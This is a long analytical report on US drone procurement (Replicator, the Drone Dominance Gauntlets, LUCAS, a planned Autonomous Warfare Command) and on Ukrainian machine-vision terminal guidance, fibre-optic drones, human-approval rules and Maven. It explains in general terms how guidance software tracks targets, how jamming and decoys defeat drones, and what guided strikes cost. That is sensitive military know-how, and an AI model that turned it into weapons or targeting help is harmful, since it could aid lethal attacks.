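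Replicator's money came late, partly because Congress didn't pass the 2024 defence budget until March of that year, six months into the financial year. Congress never passed a regular budget for 2025, and the Pentagon spent the whole year under a continuing resolution, which largely freezes each budget line at the previous year's amount. This makes new projects harder to fund, and Replicator didn't have a budget line of its own. To pay for the first group of drones, officials had to find programmes that were underspending and ask Congress to move the money. Kumar said the team never thought it needed a bigger total, so the budget problems probably delayed Replicator more than they reduced the number of drones it could buy.

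The change of president in January 2025 may have made this worse. One former official told The Washington Times that the Trump administration at first gave Replicator very low priority because it was a Biden project. Another said that the services bought fewer drones during the handover, and that DIU bought some itself to make up for it. But Pete Hegseth, the new defense secretary, praised Replicator to Congress that year.

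The last cause is training. The Wall Street Journal's sources said troops struggled to work out how to use some of the systems in the field, according to UNN's *US military faces difficulties deploying AI-based weapons*. David Berger, a former head of the Marine Corps, warned at Brookings that training centres need their own drones, sometimes before the front line gets any, because otherwise troops first use the equipment on deployment. With only hundreds of drones available, sending one to a training centre leaves one fewer for the Pacific. The Belfer Center's *Is Replicator Replicable?* argues more broadly that a service has to change its doctrine, organisation and training before new equipment is fully useful, and buying equipment faster does not shorten that process.

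Allen said that an army brigade commander visited the Replicator office in about May 2025. The brigade had owned no modern drones a year earlier, but it now had Switchblades, Ghost-Xs and C-100s, which had been among its most lethal weapons in exercises. The commander's staff spent about an hour listing what still needed fixing.

The choice of unfinished products, small factories and late money can explain many of the missing deliveries. Problems with software and training can't account for many of them, because a factory can ship a drone that no software can coordinate and no soldier has trained on. Those problems matter more for whether the drones that did arrive were of much use, which a count of deliveries would not measure.

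### A new office and a $54.6 billion request

By September 2025 the Pentagon had moved Replicator's drones from DIU to the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, or DAWG, a new office in Special Operations Command, which runs the American special forces. Counter-drone work went to a separate task force. Some insiders told The Washington Times that Special Operations Command was good at developing equipment quickly. Others feared that the rest of the forces would lose access to a programme meant for all of them.

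DAWG started with $225.9 million for the 2026 financial year. For 2027 the White House asked for $54.6 billion, about 240 times as much, according to Defense One's *The Pentagon’s $54 billion bet on autonomous warfare*. Only about $1 billion of that was in the regular defence budget. The rest depended on reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass some budget bills by a simple majority. DAWG would have had up to five years to commit the reconciliation money, and would have needed that time, because an office that handled $226 million the year before does not have enough contracting officers and lawyers to spend more than $50 billion sensibly in one year.

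Congress has not approved the request and now looks unlikely to approve most of it in that form. Senate appropriators were already doubtful about another defence reconciliation bill in June (Novelly, *'A terrible risk'*, 2026). In November Mike Rogers, the Republican chair of the House Armed Services Committee, said that a $350 billion reconciliation bill was "not going to happen" (Newsroom America, *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill*, 2026). He left open the possibility of a smaller bill, mainly to cover the budget shortfall caused by operations in Venezuela and Iran.

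The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* proposes moving nearly $69 billion of the one-time money into the regular budget. Drones are one of the committee's priorities, but $9.4 billion of the money goes to the Golden Dome missile shield, and the committee has also moved large munitions contracts into the regular budget. DAWG's share is therefore probably far below the roughly $53 billion it hoped to get through reconciliation. The committee argues in its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* that progress on drones and munitions needs steady yearly funding and that "one-time infusions of cash alone" won't achieve it. Replicator's experience supports that view. But the bill is one committee's proposal, and the financial year it covers began in October.

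In July 2026 Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to create a single manager for its unmanned systems (Williams, 2026, *Under new management*). By October DAWG had become Joint Task Force-Autonomous Warfare and answered to that manager. Three organizations have therefore been responsible for Replicator's drones in little more than a year. Each move may have been reasonable, but companies with contracts have to get to know new officials every time.

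DAWG's main idea was to put software first. It worked with technology firms on programs that could run on many cheap drones and coordinate them, and it sent back lessons from live tests. This should shorten the update cycle, because changing code is faster than changing an airframe. One team that began under DAWG, Task Force Easy, works on improving small attack drones faster and on training the people who fly them. Its commander, Colonel Michael Penn, says in *U.S. military debuts new Task Force Easy* (Vincent, 2026) that American forces adapt new technology more slowly than their enemies, and the task force is too new to have changed that.

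### Buying drones by competition

The Drone Dominance Program, which began in 2025, has a narrower aim than Replicator. It seeks more than 200,000 small drones by 2027, most of them one-way attack drones of the kind both sides fly in Ukraine. The Pentagon chooses them through competitions called Gauntlets, in which military operators fly companies' working drones on set missions at an army base. The organisers publish a ranking, and the companies near the top receive orders. Firms that have only a concept cannot compete, so the format removes one of Replicator's worst problems before the Pentagon places any large order.

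The Pentagon also said in a plan published in December 2025 that it would cut the price it pays per drone from about $5,000 in the first round to about $2,300 by the last, and the number of suppliers from twelve to five. The remaining suppliers would get larger orders, which would give them a reason to invest in their factories. But the low price could tempt companies to use cheaper radios, which are easier to jam.

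Gauntlet 1 took place at Fort Benning, Georgia, in early 2026 and led to orders for about 30,000 drones. Gauntlet 2 followed at Fort Carson, Colorado, in late summer. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program*, reports that operators flew 1,858 sorties with 23 types of drone from 19 companies. Perennial Autonomy came first in the ranking for long-distance strikes, and Neros came first in the ranking for fighting at close quarters. The Pentagon plans to buy about 60,000 drones from the nine companies in the two rankings.

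DIU pointed to a big improvement in range. Only 24 percent of drones reached 10 kilometres in the first Gauntlet, while all 11 types that operators tested at long distance in the second reached 15. The comparison overstates the improvement a little, because the first figure seems to count individual drones while the second counts types, and a type could qualify with one good flight after several bad ones. The change is still large for six months, and it suggests that regular competitions shorten the update cycle, since a company that does badly in March can return with a better drone in September.

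It is much less clear how many drones soldiers have, because there is no reliable public count of deliveries. So far 30,000 drones have been ordered and another 60,000 are planned. To meet the target, the remaining rounds would have to supply at least 110,000 more. Gauntlet 3 should start about six months after Gauntlet 2, and Gauntlet 4, the last round, about six months after that. Orders from Gauntlet 4 would come in late 2027 at the earliest, which leaves factories very little time to build the drones.

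If the drones do arrive, the next shortage will be of pilots, because each drone will need one, as in Ukraine. An army can store 90,000 drones in warehouses fairly easily, but pilots lose their skill if they don't fly. The Pentagon will therefore have to use up thousands of drones in practice, which it can afford at $5,000 each. So far the programme has clearly sped up bulk buying, but how soon after delivery troops can use the drones competently remains untested.

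### LUCAS: from the Pentagon courtyard to Iran

The fastest American case so far is LUCAS, the Low-Cost Uncrewed Combat Attack System, a one-way attack drone that the Arizona company SpektreWorks modelled on Iran's Shahed-136. Russia has fired thousands of Shahed-136s at Ukrainian cities. LUCAS has a triangular wing, a small propeller engine and a warhead, and costs about $35,000.

Hegseth showed LUCAS to the press in the Pentagon courtyard in July 2025. In early December Central Command, which directs American forces in the Middle East, announced that it had a LUCAS squadron in the region. On 28 February 2026 American forces used LUCAS against Iran in the opening strikes of the war, the first time they had fired drones of this kind in combat. LUCAS went from first showing to deployment in less than five months, and to combat in less than three more. A squadron that goes to war evidently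 has trained people and supplies, so this counts as fielding by any strict definition.

However, the July date makes the programme look faster than it was. Kumar, who left DIU early in 2025, said at Brookings that DIU had started reverse-engineering the Shahed before the Pentagon made the project public. SpektreWorks had also built a practice target that imitated the Iranian drone. Iran had done most of the design work, and Russia's attacks on Ukraine had shown that the design was useful. Ghost Shark also grew out of an existing vehicle, so the quickest projects in both countries started from something that already worked.

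LUCAS also had an easier task than most of Replicator's drones. It flies to a set location and explodes, so it doesn't need to recognise a tank, communicate with other makes of drone or return to base. A slow, noisy drone is fairly easy to shoot down, but at this price the attacker can send several and make the defender spend more on stopping them. There is little public information on how many LUCAS drones the United States owns or how many reached their targets, so their use in combat is still weak evidence about either production or effectiveness.

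### How much these drones decide

Hicks called Replicator's systems "autonomous", and they automate much of the flying and navigation. The ones the Pentagon has named publicly mostly leave the choice of target to a person.

| Drone | Who chooses the target | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Switchblade 600 | An operator, from live video | The drone steers itself to the marked target; the operator can call off the strike |
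| Ghost-X and C-100 | Nobody; they mainly scout | An operator or a planned route guides the flight |
| Small attack drones from the Gauntlets | A pilot, from live video | The pilot usually steers to the end |
| LUCAS | Planners, usually before launch | The drone flies to the coordinates; calling it back depends on a working data link |

All of these systems have a human in the loop, provided that means a person chooses the specific target. LUCAS fits this definition least well, because the planner may choose a building hours before the drone reaches it, and a bus may have parked outside in the meantime. Cruise missiles have the same weakness, and armed forces have used them for decades. But LUCAS costs less, which matters because planners who can afford hundreds of strikes have to check the target of each one.

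The small drones are not more autonomous partly because of cost. Allen estimated in 2025 that a chip that can pick out a weak point on a tank, such as its tracks, would double the price of a $1,000 drone, but expected such chips to be cheap enough within about two years. Allen thought the decision to send a drone after a tank would then matter more, because the drone would do more of the killing itself. Ukraine is already adding cheaper forms of this guidance.

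The Pentagon is also working towards drones that coordinate with each other. Shield AI, an American software company, is due to install its Hivemind program on LUCAS, according to Defense One. This would let a group of drones divide up work without a pilot for each aircraft. The drones would not necessarily choose what to attack, but letting them do so would be a smaller step because they would already be exchanging information and assigning tasks. Makers of drone interceptors have also faced the problem of how one person can supervise such a group.

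Defense One's article goes further and calls human approval a "mathematical impossibility" with thousands of drones. This looks too strong. If 1,000 drones each need one approval and each approval takes 30 seconds, one person would need more than eight hours, but 50 people would need only ten minutes. That is fast enough for bombing parked aircraft but much too slow against a moving column. Fifty trained people with good data links would also be expensive, and the Pentagon is buying these systems partly to reduce staffing. A commander under pressure could approve targets in batches, with only a few seconds' thought for each. American policy requires "appropriate" human judgment but doesn't specify how long each decision should take.

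### The Autonomous Warfare Command

After these reorganisations, Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command, which is meant to be permanent, in a speech at the Marine base at Quantico on 30 September 2026. It would be responsible for both buying drones and using them in combat. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that it would have a four-star commander and "service-like authorities". The closest model is Special Operations Command, which Congress gave its own budget and the right to buy its own equipment in the 1980s. The army, navy and air force would also create career paths for people who work with robots and drones.

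A team called Project Agincourt, named after the 1415 battle in which English longbowmen beat a larger French army in expensive armour, is preparing for the command's creation. Owen West, who took leave from running DIU, leads the project with Max Strasiser, a senior enlisted Navy SEAL who has developed uncrewed systems. They are to test what Hegseth calls "warfighting acquisition". In an ordinary programme, complaints from the field pass through several headquarters before reaching an engineer. Under the new model, operators would work directly with companies, and front-line units would control more of the money.

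West and Strasiser set their deadlines in a one-page memo on 30 November, which Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, describes:

- by 4 December 2026, send instructions to the forces and direct the services on the new career fields;
- by 31 December, consult Congress on the command's powers;
- by 7 January 2027, put forward a commander;
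- by 1 October 2027, reach initial operational capability, meaning that the command can do at least part of its job.

A year is quick for a new four-star headquarters, but the opening date is a poor guide to when the forces will have more drones, since a headquarters can open on time with half its staff and no drones in stock.

The case for the command draws on Replicator's problems. Software that coordinates several services' drones belongs to none of them, and Kumar said that Replicator had left open who would own and maintain it. A permanent command with its own budget line could do both, and would be harder for the next administration to neglect. It could also keep experienced people together. Allen doubted that the Pentagon had enough good programme managers to run many Replicators at once.

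Hicks and Sherman had considered a centralised design and rejected it after looking at an earlier task force that Robert Gates, a former defense secretary, had used to get surveillance drones to Iraq and Afghanistan. The task force delivered equipment, but in their view it left little lasting change in the services that would have to buy and maintain drones afterwards. Replicator therefore left purchasing with the services. The new command is centralised, and the danger is that an army general with a tight budget will treat drones as someone else's job. But the services had decades to adopt drones by themselves and were mostly slow to do so. A strong command seems worth trying, provided that ordinary brigades can still buy and train with their own drones.

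The command doesn't exist yet, so it has not improved any of the four measures of speed. Its promoters talk mainly about the update cycle. Allen said that Ukraine sends out software updates in days or weeks, while the Pentagon typically takes months or years. The new career fields should help units become competent sooner, but a specialist who starts training in 2027 will not be experienced until about 2030.

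The command also needs legislation from Congress. Vincent reports that creating a unified combatant command, which directs forces from several services, requires legislation and other major reforms. West and Strasiser wrote that without that legislation, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". Hegseth could probably use this to lend staff and some purchasing powers to the headquarters, but a later secretary could take them back just as easily. Congress would still have to approve a separate budget, and the Senate has to confirm any four-star commander.

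## Ukraine: adding machine vision to cheap drones

The small attack drones that the Pentagon is buying through its Gauntlets resemble ones that Ukraine and Russia already build in the millions. Ukrainian companies now sell a small computer and camera that let such a drone finish its attack after jamming cuts it off from its pilot. One company's module went from prototype to more than 50,000 units in about two years. The pilot still chooses the target, but often can't change it afterwards.

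### The last few hundred metres

An ordinary first-person-view (FPV) drone sends video to its pilot and receives steering commands by radio. The pilot may be ten kilometres away, so a hill or a tall building can block the signal as the drone descends. Jammers make signal loss much worse. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 paper based on dozens of interviews, describes portable Russian jammers that cover 200 to 300 metres around a valuable vehicle or position. A drone that enters that area loses contact with its pilot just when accurate steering matters most. Larger jammers cover much more ground, and Ukraine's own jammers frequently interfere with Ukrainian drones.

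Pilots who expected to lose the signal would sometimes climb, point the drone at the target and hope that inertia took it there, according to *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck* (Jajcay, 2025). That may work against a parked truck, but it is a poor way to hit a doorway or anything that moves. At 100 kilometres an hour, a drone needs about eleven seconds to cross the last 300 metres, and a truck doing 40 kilometres an hour moves 120 metres in that time.

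Jajcay, a former Slovak officer, spent six months on a Ukrainian drone team in 2024 and 2025 and tallied the results. Enemy jamming ended 31 percent of the team's sorties. Ukrainian jamming that nobody had warned the team about ended another 3 percent, and interference from other drones ended at least 3 percent.

### What the pilot decides

Terminal guidance products differ, but most of them work roughly like this:

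1. The pilot flies the drone towards the target by hand, watching the video.
2. The pilot places a cursor over an object on the screen and flips a switch. The software stores what that part of the picture looks like.
3. In each new frame, the software searches for the closest match, allowing for the object to turn and to grow larger as the drone approaches.
4. A second program steers the drone towards the match.
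5. If the radio link fails, the software repeats steps 3 and 4 until impact.

The New York Times' *The Dawn of the A.I. Drone* (2025) describes an attack of this kind near Borysivka, a village on the Russian border. Jammers had stopped two ordinary drones from hitting a warehouse where a Russian drone team seemed to be hiding. A pilot called Lipa made the third attempt with a Bumblebee, a drone from a venture led by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. Lipa's navigator compared the video with a digital map and agreed it was the right building, and Lipa flipped the switch. The drone lost its signal on the way down but still hit an outside wall. Nobody could tell whether it had hurt anyone.

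Two people chose that building and had time to check it against a map. The software only guided the drone there. The attack had a human in the loop, but once the signal failed nobody could have called it off. While the link holds, a pilot can usually intervene. In a test that the newspaper also watched, a pilot twice let the software chase a moving car and took back control just before impact.

Improvements in range have lengthened the period in which nobody may be able to intervene. The Ukrainian company NORDA Dynamics makes a guidance module called Underdog, which at first could take control of a drone 400 metres from its target. By summer 2025, the fifth version of its software had increased that distance to 2,000 metres. At 100 kilometres an hour, a drone covers the first distance in about 14 seconds and the second in about 72. In that longer time, a bus could stop next to a targeted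 truck, or the truck's crew could get out and surrender.

Locking on from further away defeats jamming but gives the pilot a worse picture to judge by. A vehicle two kilometres from a cheap camera may fill only a few pixels, which can weaken the human decision that is supposed to justify the strike. Reuters' *Ukrainian drone pilots look to AI for battlefield edge* (2025) describes a pilot who needed guidance to strike "what appeared to be a Russian tank" 20 kilometres away.

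Some software also suggests what to attack. A Ukrainian soldier told Martyshchenko, in *Znaishov* (“Found It”, 2026), that the AI can put a square around a target a kilometre away before the soldier has noticed anything there. The soldier still has to approve the target, but checking one the software has marked is much more exposed to automation bias than finding one unaided.

### How much guidance improves the hit rate

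The usual claim, which comes from CSIS's interviews, is that guidance raises the hit rate from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. The Christian Science Monitor published an earlier estimate that a Ukrainian official had given Reuters. There are also two newer claims. The drone news site DroneXL (2026) quotes one from a pamphlet for the Bumblebee, and Litnarovych of UNITED24 Media repeats the other from a British military broadcaster's report.

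| Source | Date of the figure | Without guidance | With guidance | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Christian Science Monitor | July 2024 | 30–50%; as low as 10% for new pilots | About 80% | One unnamed official; the 80% was a prediction |
| Jajcay | 2024–25 | 43% | None given | One team's own count |
| CSIS | March 2025 | 10–20% | 70–80% | Interviews, partly with manufacturers; no published flight records |
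| DroneXL | Reported January 2026 | None given | Over 70% | A sales pamphlet |
| Litnarovych | May 2026 | None given | Novices up to four times more effective | Second-hand, and "up to" describes the best case |

None of these compares the same pilots attacking similar targets with and without guidance. CSIS also gives a second set of success rates for unguided drones, 10 to 15 percent for most missions and 30 to 50 percent for highly skilled pilots. Its summary that guidance makes success "three to four times" more likely fits only a starting rate of about 20 percent. From 10 percent, the improvement would be seven or eight times. A guided drone can also count as successful if it lands within a "reasonable radius", where it may disable a tank without destroying it.

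By Jajcay's figures, jamming and interference ended about 37 percent of the team's sorties. If guidance had saved all those flights, and each had hit and exploded, the team's hit rate would have risen from 43 to about 80 percent. So a hit rate of 70 to 80 percent is possible, but the guidance would have to work nearly every time for a team like this one. Novices have more to gain because they lose more drones through bad flying. But if a new pilot hits 10 percent of the time, a fourfold improvement brings that only to 40 percent.

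Suppose a brigade wants to hit 100 vehicles. At a 20 percent hit rate without guidance, it would need 500 drones on average. At 70 percent with guidance, it would need about 143. Jajcay put the cost of a sortie at about $500 in materials, and CSIS was quoted $50 to $100 for a guidance module. The 100 hits would cost about $250,000 without guidance and about $86,000 with the more expensive module. A strike took Jajcay's team about 15 minutes in good conditions. At that pace, a crew would spend about 21 minutes per hit with guidance, instead of 75.

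At Jajcay's rate of 43 percent, the brigade would need 233 drones without guidance, and the reduction from adding guidance would fall to about 40 percent. The calculation also assumes that each flight's outcome is independent of the others, but a jammer beside the target may stop every unguided drone a crew sends.

Still, the modules could be worth buying even if guidance falls far short of the advertised 80 percent hit rate. A $100 module raises the cost of a $500 sortie by a fifth, so it pays for itself if the hit rate also rises by a fifth, for instance from 43 to 52 percent.

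### Why the equipment changes so quickly

Ukraine's companies mostly add guidance to drones that already exist. The Fourth Law sells a module with a camera and a small computer board that fits between the rails where the drone's front camera usually sits, so a new guidance program doesn't require a new drone. This matters because Ukrainian forces used about 400 types of drone in a single month, according to *Ukraine's Pursuit of Drone Autonomy* by Ukraine's Arms Monitor. Fitting a module to a new model still takes ZIR, another maker, several weeks to a month.

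Brigades can also choose from many makers. The Australian Army Research Centre counts seven Ukrainian drone companies in 2022 and more than 500 in 2025. If one firm's radio stops working against a new jammer, a brigade can try another firm's, but mechanics then have to keep many slightly different drones running.

Engineers learn about problems directly from drone pilots. NORDA gave early modules to front-line teams and used their feedback to improve them. The American company Skydio had to learn the same way. Its X2 drone met US Army requirements from the early 2010s, when American forces faced little jamming. It used fixed frequencies that Russian jammers easily blocked. CSIS reports that Skydio staff made more than 30 visits to Ukraine between 2022 and 2024 while developing a replacement.

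Brave1, a government platform started in 2023, connects these companies with money and customers. It gives grants, arranges trials with military units and runs an online market for equipment. Units earn points for strikes they can prove on video and can spend the points in that market on drones of their choice. They can therefore stop ordering a product that no longer works without waiting for a ministry to rewrite a specification. The army has also begun approving guidance modules as separate products, so it can buy them in bulk for many kinds of drone.

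The war also supplies the pictures needed to train the software. Avengers, a team at the defence ministry, has built a large collection of labelled combat footage, with a separate test set that includes tanks in different colours, under nets and hidden in bushes. Approved companies can train small programs on footage similar to what their own drones' cameras record, without taking the secret material away. In 2026 the government extended this access to foreign partners, according to UNN's *The Cabinet of Ministers allowed training AI for drones on combat data*. Mykhailo Fedorov, then defence minister, described the exchange in May as access to "real data from a modern war" in return for faster development (quoted in The Insider's *General AI* (2026)).

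The length of the update cycle depends on what has to change. The makers of Zvook, a network of microphones that recognises aircraft by their sound, need about a week to record a new type of drone and can then update every station remotely. Drone guidance takes longer to improve. NORDA took over a year to get from its first tests on stationary objects to the 2,000-metre version. That is still very fast compared with a Pentagon programme, but it would be an exaggeration to say that Ukraine updates its drones every week.

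CSIS heard that soldiers could learn to use the automatic functions in 30 minutes to a day. But with most systems, someone still has to fly the drone to within sight of the target, and the standard Ukrainian pilot course takes about five weeks.

### How many drones have it

Fedorov said in September 2026, after leaving the ministry, that drones of all kinds were making more than 95 percent of battlefield strikes (Thomas (2026), in *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*). This figure includes drones that a pilot steers all the way to the target, although it is often quoted in discussions of AI.

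Estimates of Ukraine's drone output differ widely. The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, estimates that Ukraine made close to three million FPV drones in 2025 and Russia around two million. The Australian Army Research Centre gives 4.5 million for Ukraine and says capacity could double in 2026 if foreign governments paid for it. The lower figure for Ukraine seems safer. The higher one may describe what factories could make or what the government planned to buy, and the centre also says output rose 900 percent from 5,000 drones a year, when the rise would be 900-fold.

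In 2024, Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones out of nearly two million, or about 0.5 percent. A CSIS author estimated that Ukraine wanted to raise this share to half in 2025 (Breaking Defense, 2025). It probably didn't get close. By the end of that year, NORDA had supplied just over 50,000 guidance modules, equal to less than 2 percent of 2025 production. Other companies also sell modules, and Pavlov and Hunder reported for Reuters in November 2025 that Ukraine had dozens of such systems, some in thousands of drones. But equipping half of three million drones would take about 30 companies of NORDA's size, and The New York Times still found drones under full human control "far more abundant" that December.

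Ukraine has not published the share of its drones that have machine-vision guidance in 2026, but the number has clearly grown. According to *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026), large-scale use of guidance began in 2025 on FPV drones and in 2026 on larger fixed-wing drones. Since the spring, Ukraine has used the fixed-wing type against Russian supply convoys up to about 150 miles behind the front. Ukraine makes tens of thousands of these larger drones a year, compared with millions of FPV drones, so guidance could become standard on the larger type while most small drones still lack it.

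### Where guidance fails

In the summer of 2025 most specialists were unimpressed by machine vision on drones. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) quotes a Ukrainian manufacturer who had tested it for nearly two years and still called it "raw". The technology had trouble following moving targets, and FPV cameras could not recognise targets 500 metres away. Russia had similar problems. In one video from January 2024, a Lancet loitering munition locked onto an armoured vehicle, then turned aside at the last moment and hit a pile of debris.

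Axe thinks that guidance has since largely solved the jamming problem. That is plausible for drones that follow a target a pilot has already marked, but much less so for drones that have to find targets themselves. An officer in Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces says in Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* that AI-assisted drones in battlefield tests regularly missed tanks that human pilots could see. Another developer told the site that its software could identify Russian vehicles with more than 80 percent certainty, but that figure measures only image recognition, not whether a drone can reach its target without crashing.

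Visual guidance needs a clear picture, so fog, smoke and darkness interfere with it. Snow can change a landscape enough to cause errors in a program trained on summer footage. Thermal cameras help at night but are expensive, and Jajcay found that night vision doubled the price of a drone.

Both armies also put out inflatable tanks and fake guns. After Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb, a drone attack on Russian airfields in June 2025, Russian crews repainted aircraft and put tyres on them so that the aircraft would no longer match a drone's stored images. Developers can retrain the software to recognise the altered aircraft, which gives the Russians a reason to alter them again.

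Objects that look alike are a harder problem. NORDA's test used a single car on open farmland, so the software never had to tell it apart from others. On a busy road, a program might lose sight of a van behind a bus and then follow a different one. Better tracking should reduce such errors, but it can't show who is inside a vehicle. ZIR's software recognises infantry and tanks, and also "civilian automobiles" and minivans, because soldiers travel in them. Families travel in them too, and the difference may not be visible from the air.

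Adding a guidance module doesn't prevent many drone failures, such as those caused by bad batteries or dud fuses. About a quarter of the drones that Jajcay's team received had a fault that kept them on the ground, and in about 10 percent of sorties the drone reached its target but the warhead didn't explode. Rushed production by hundreds of small workshops explains much of this.

Ukraine assembled over 96 percent of the drones it used in 2024, but it also depends on foreign parts. China dominates the supply of small motors, batteries and cameras, and it bans the sale of key drone components to Ukraine. Companies can often buy through middlemen or substitute other parts, but this causes delays and uneven quality. The onboard computers are often ordinary commercial ones, such as the British Raspberry Pi, so Russia can easily obtain them too.

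Russian forces have also adapted in simpler ways. They hang nets over positions and weld cages onto vehicles, which stop guided drones as effectively as unguided ones. By 2024 they had placed jammers along the front line, so a drone could lose its signal long before its pilot saw a target to lock onto. Terminal guidance doesn't help until the drone gets through the jamming. It might do so by holding its height and course until the signal returns, which one widely used Ukrainian module lets it do.

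### The fibre-optic alternative

A drone can also avoid jamming by not using radio. A fibre-optic drone unwinds a thin glass cable as it flies, and the cable carries video to the pilot and commands to the drone as pulses of light. The pilot sees a clear picture until impact and can steer the drone away at the last second, so this is the only one of the three methods that reliably keeps a human in control throughout the flight.

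| | Radio | Radio with terminal guidance | Fibre-optic cable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jamming near the target | Usually ends the attack | The drone flies on | No effect |
| Calling off the strike | Only while the link works | Only while the link works | Until impact, unless the cable breaks |
| Extra cost on a $500 drone | None | $50–100 | About $500 for 10 km of cable (2025) |
| Typical problem | Jammers, hills, buildings | The software loses the target or follows the wrong one | The cable snags and limits the route |

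Russia was the first to adopt fibre-optic cable on a large scale, from mid-2024, partly because machine vision wasn't ready. Ukraine spent 2025 catching up. Jajcay, who had not flown these drones, heard from several pilots who resisted using them because the cable catches on obstacles and makes it hard to circle or double back. Cable was also scarce. Yet by September 2026 fibre-optic drones made up 70 percent of the drones Ukraine's National Guard used, up from about a fifth (Vivdych (2026), in *20% to 70%*).

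The National Guard is only one part of Ukraine's forces, but the change undercuts the most common argument for autonomy. The Guard operates under constant jamming and has moved most of its drones to fibre-optic control, which keeps the pilot in control. If few of these drones also carry machine-vision guidance, no more than about 30 percent of the Guard's drones can have it.

Fibre-optic cable won't replace machine-vision guidance everywhere. A drone attacking convoys 100 miles away can't trail a cable that far, and a cable doesn't help an unskilled pilot fly better. Each fibre-optic drone also needs a pilot until it hits its target.

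### Ukraine's rule on human approval

Ukraine says that a human must make every decision to strike. The defence ministry's rules prohibit fully autonomous operation and require a person to verify the target in the final stages, according to UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?*, published in August 2026. Yet the same article finds no official policy or framework on deploying autonomous weapons. Geneva Call's *The Use of Unmanned Systems in Armed Conflicts* (2026) cites a Ukrainian military doctrine from January 2024 that defines both unmanned and autonomous unmanned systems, so CSIS slightly overstated the gap when it wrote in 2025 that Ukraine had no formal definition of autonomy. However, a definition in a doctrine doesn't set rules for what drone companies may build.

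The rule is also hard to apply to terminal guidance. If "final stages" means the last seconds, a drone that has lost its link breaks the rule in almost every successful attack, because nobody can verify anything by then. Ukraine evidently reads the rule more loosely and accepts a human choice made before the link failed. Small Wars Journal (2026) calls flying without a constant live link "fairly common" in Ukraine, but notes that the country officially fields nothing that selects and attacks targets without human involvement. A drone developer says Ukraine tested such weapons on Russian soldiers in 2024, but Kyiv has not confirmed this.

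Officials have sometimes sounded keener on autonomy than the rule suggests. In May 2025 Fedorov announced that Brave1 had tested a "mothership" drone in combat that could carry two FPV drones up to 300 kilometres and find and strike targets autonomously. The Institute for the Study of War thought it unclear how autonomous the system was. By the end of the year, Fedorov had told The New York Times that the government wanted to encourage "every stage of autonomy".

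People in Ukraine who want fewer limits on autonomous drones first cite the shortage of soldiers. A National Guard drone developer who goes by "Walrus" told Euromaidan Press that autonomy would let one operator attack several targets at once. Operators could also work further from the front, where the Russian drone unit Rubicon now hunts them. The shortage is a stronger argument for autonomy than jamming is, because fibre-optic cable can overcome jamming but not the shortage. But automating take-off and navigation would also ease the shortage, while still letting a person approve each target.

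Others argue that Ukraine must keep pace with Russia. Valerii Zaluzhnyi, Ukraine's former commander-in-chief, has warned that Ukraine must master autonomous drones by 2027 or face a "totally ruthless" battlefield (Euromaidan Press, *Ukraine's AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia*). Russia has reportedly killed three people in Zaporizhzhia with a drone that chose its own target (Katola (2026), *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three*). On 2 December 2026 it struck Kyiv with drones that used autonomous guidance, according to Kryzhanivska (2026), *Ukraine Drone Brief*. Some Russian designs can find and attack targets without an operator. Ukrainians who expect more of these attacks understandably resent being asked to hold back. But copying the Russian drones wouldn't necessarily protect Kyiv, because a drone that picks its own targets at the front does not stop one flying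 towards the capital.

A third argument is that human approval already means little. Andrew Hoskins, who studies AI and war at the University of Edinburgh, told UNITED24 Media that operators are under constant pressure to defer to the machine, and called the idea of a human in the loop "nonsensical". His criticism is fair when software draws squares around targets for a tired pilot. But in the attack at Borysivka, two people looked at a building, checked a map and could have decided not to strike. Rules that give operators time for such checks would address the problem better than removing the operators.

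The risk of friendly fire gives Ukraine's soldiers their own reason to keep the approval step. Trenches may be a few hundred metres apart, both armies use many of the same vehicles, and software that misses tanks in a field can also mistake a Ukrainian truck for a Russian one. Euromaidan Press found that this risk worried many Ukrainians. Nazar Bigun, a co-founder of NORDA who lives in Lviv, where funerals are held for the war dead, told The New York Times, "I think we created the monster," though he thinks the work is necessary.

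## The US Maven system: surveillance and targeting software

The Maven Smart System is the American military's main targeting software. It puts satellite images, drone video and other intelligence on one map, marks possible targets, and helps people in a headquarters choose what to strike and with which weapon. It is used much earlier in an attack than the guidance modules on Ukrainian drones, which follow a target that a pilot has already picked. More than 100,000 people use Maven, and it helped American forces strike thousands of targets in Iran in 2026. Its rollout started fast, slowed for several years and then sped up sharply, even though it should be among the easiest systems to field quickly because extra copies need no factory.

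### From drone video to a shared map

Project Maven began in April 2017 because American drones were recording far more video than anyone could watch. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* says that some drones in Iraq and Afghanistan filmed around the clock and nobody reviewed the footage. The satellite imaging company Maxar told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to look through one day of its images, so keeping up would take about 31,000 analysts.

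Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, set up a small team under Drew Cukor, a Marine colonel, to use software for the first review of drone video. The encyclopedia article *Project Maven* puts the initial funding at $70 million. By December 2017 the team's first programs were labelling people and vehicles in drone video from the Middle East. Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data company Palantir became the main partner.

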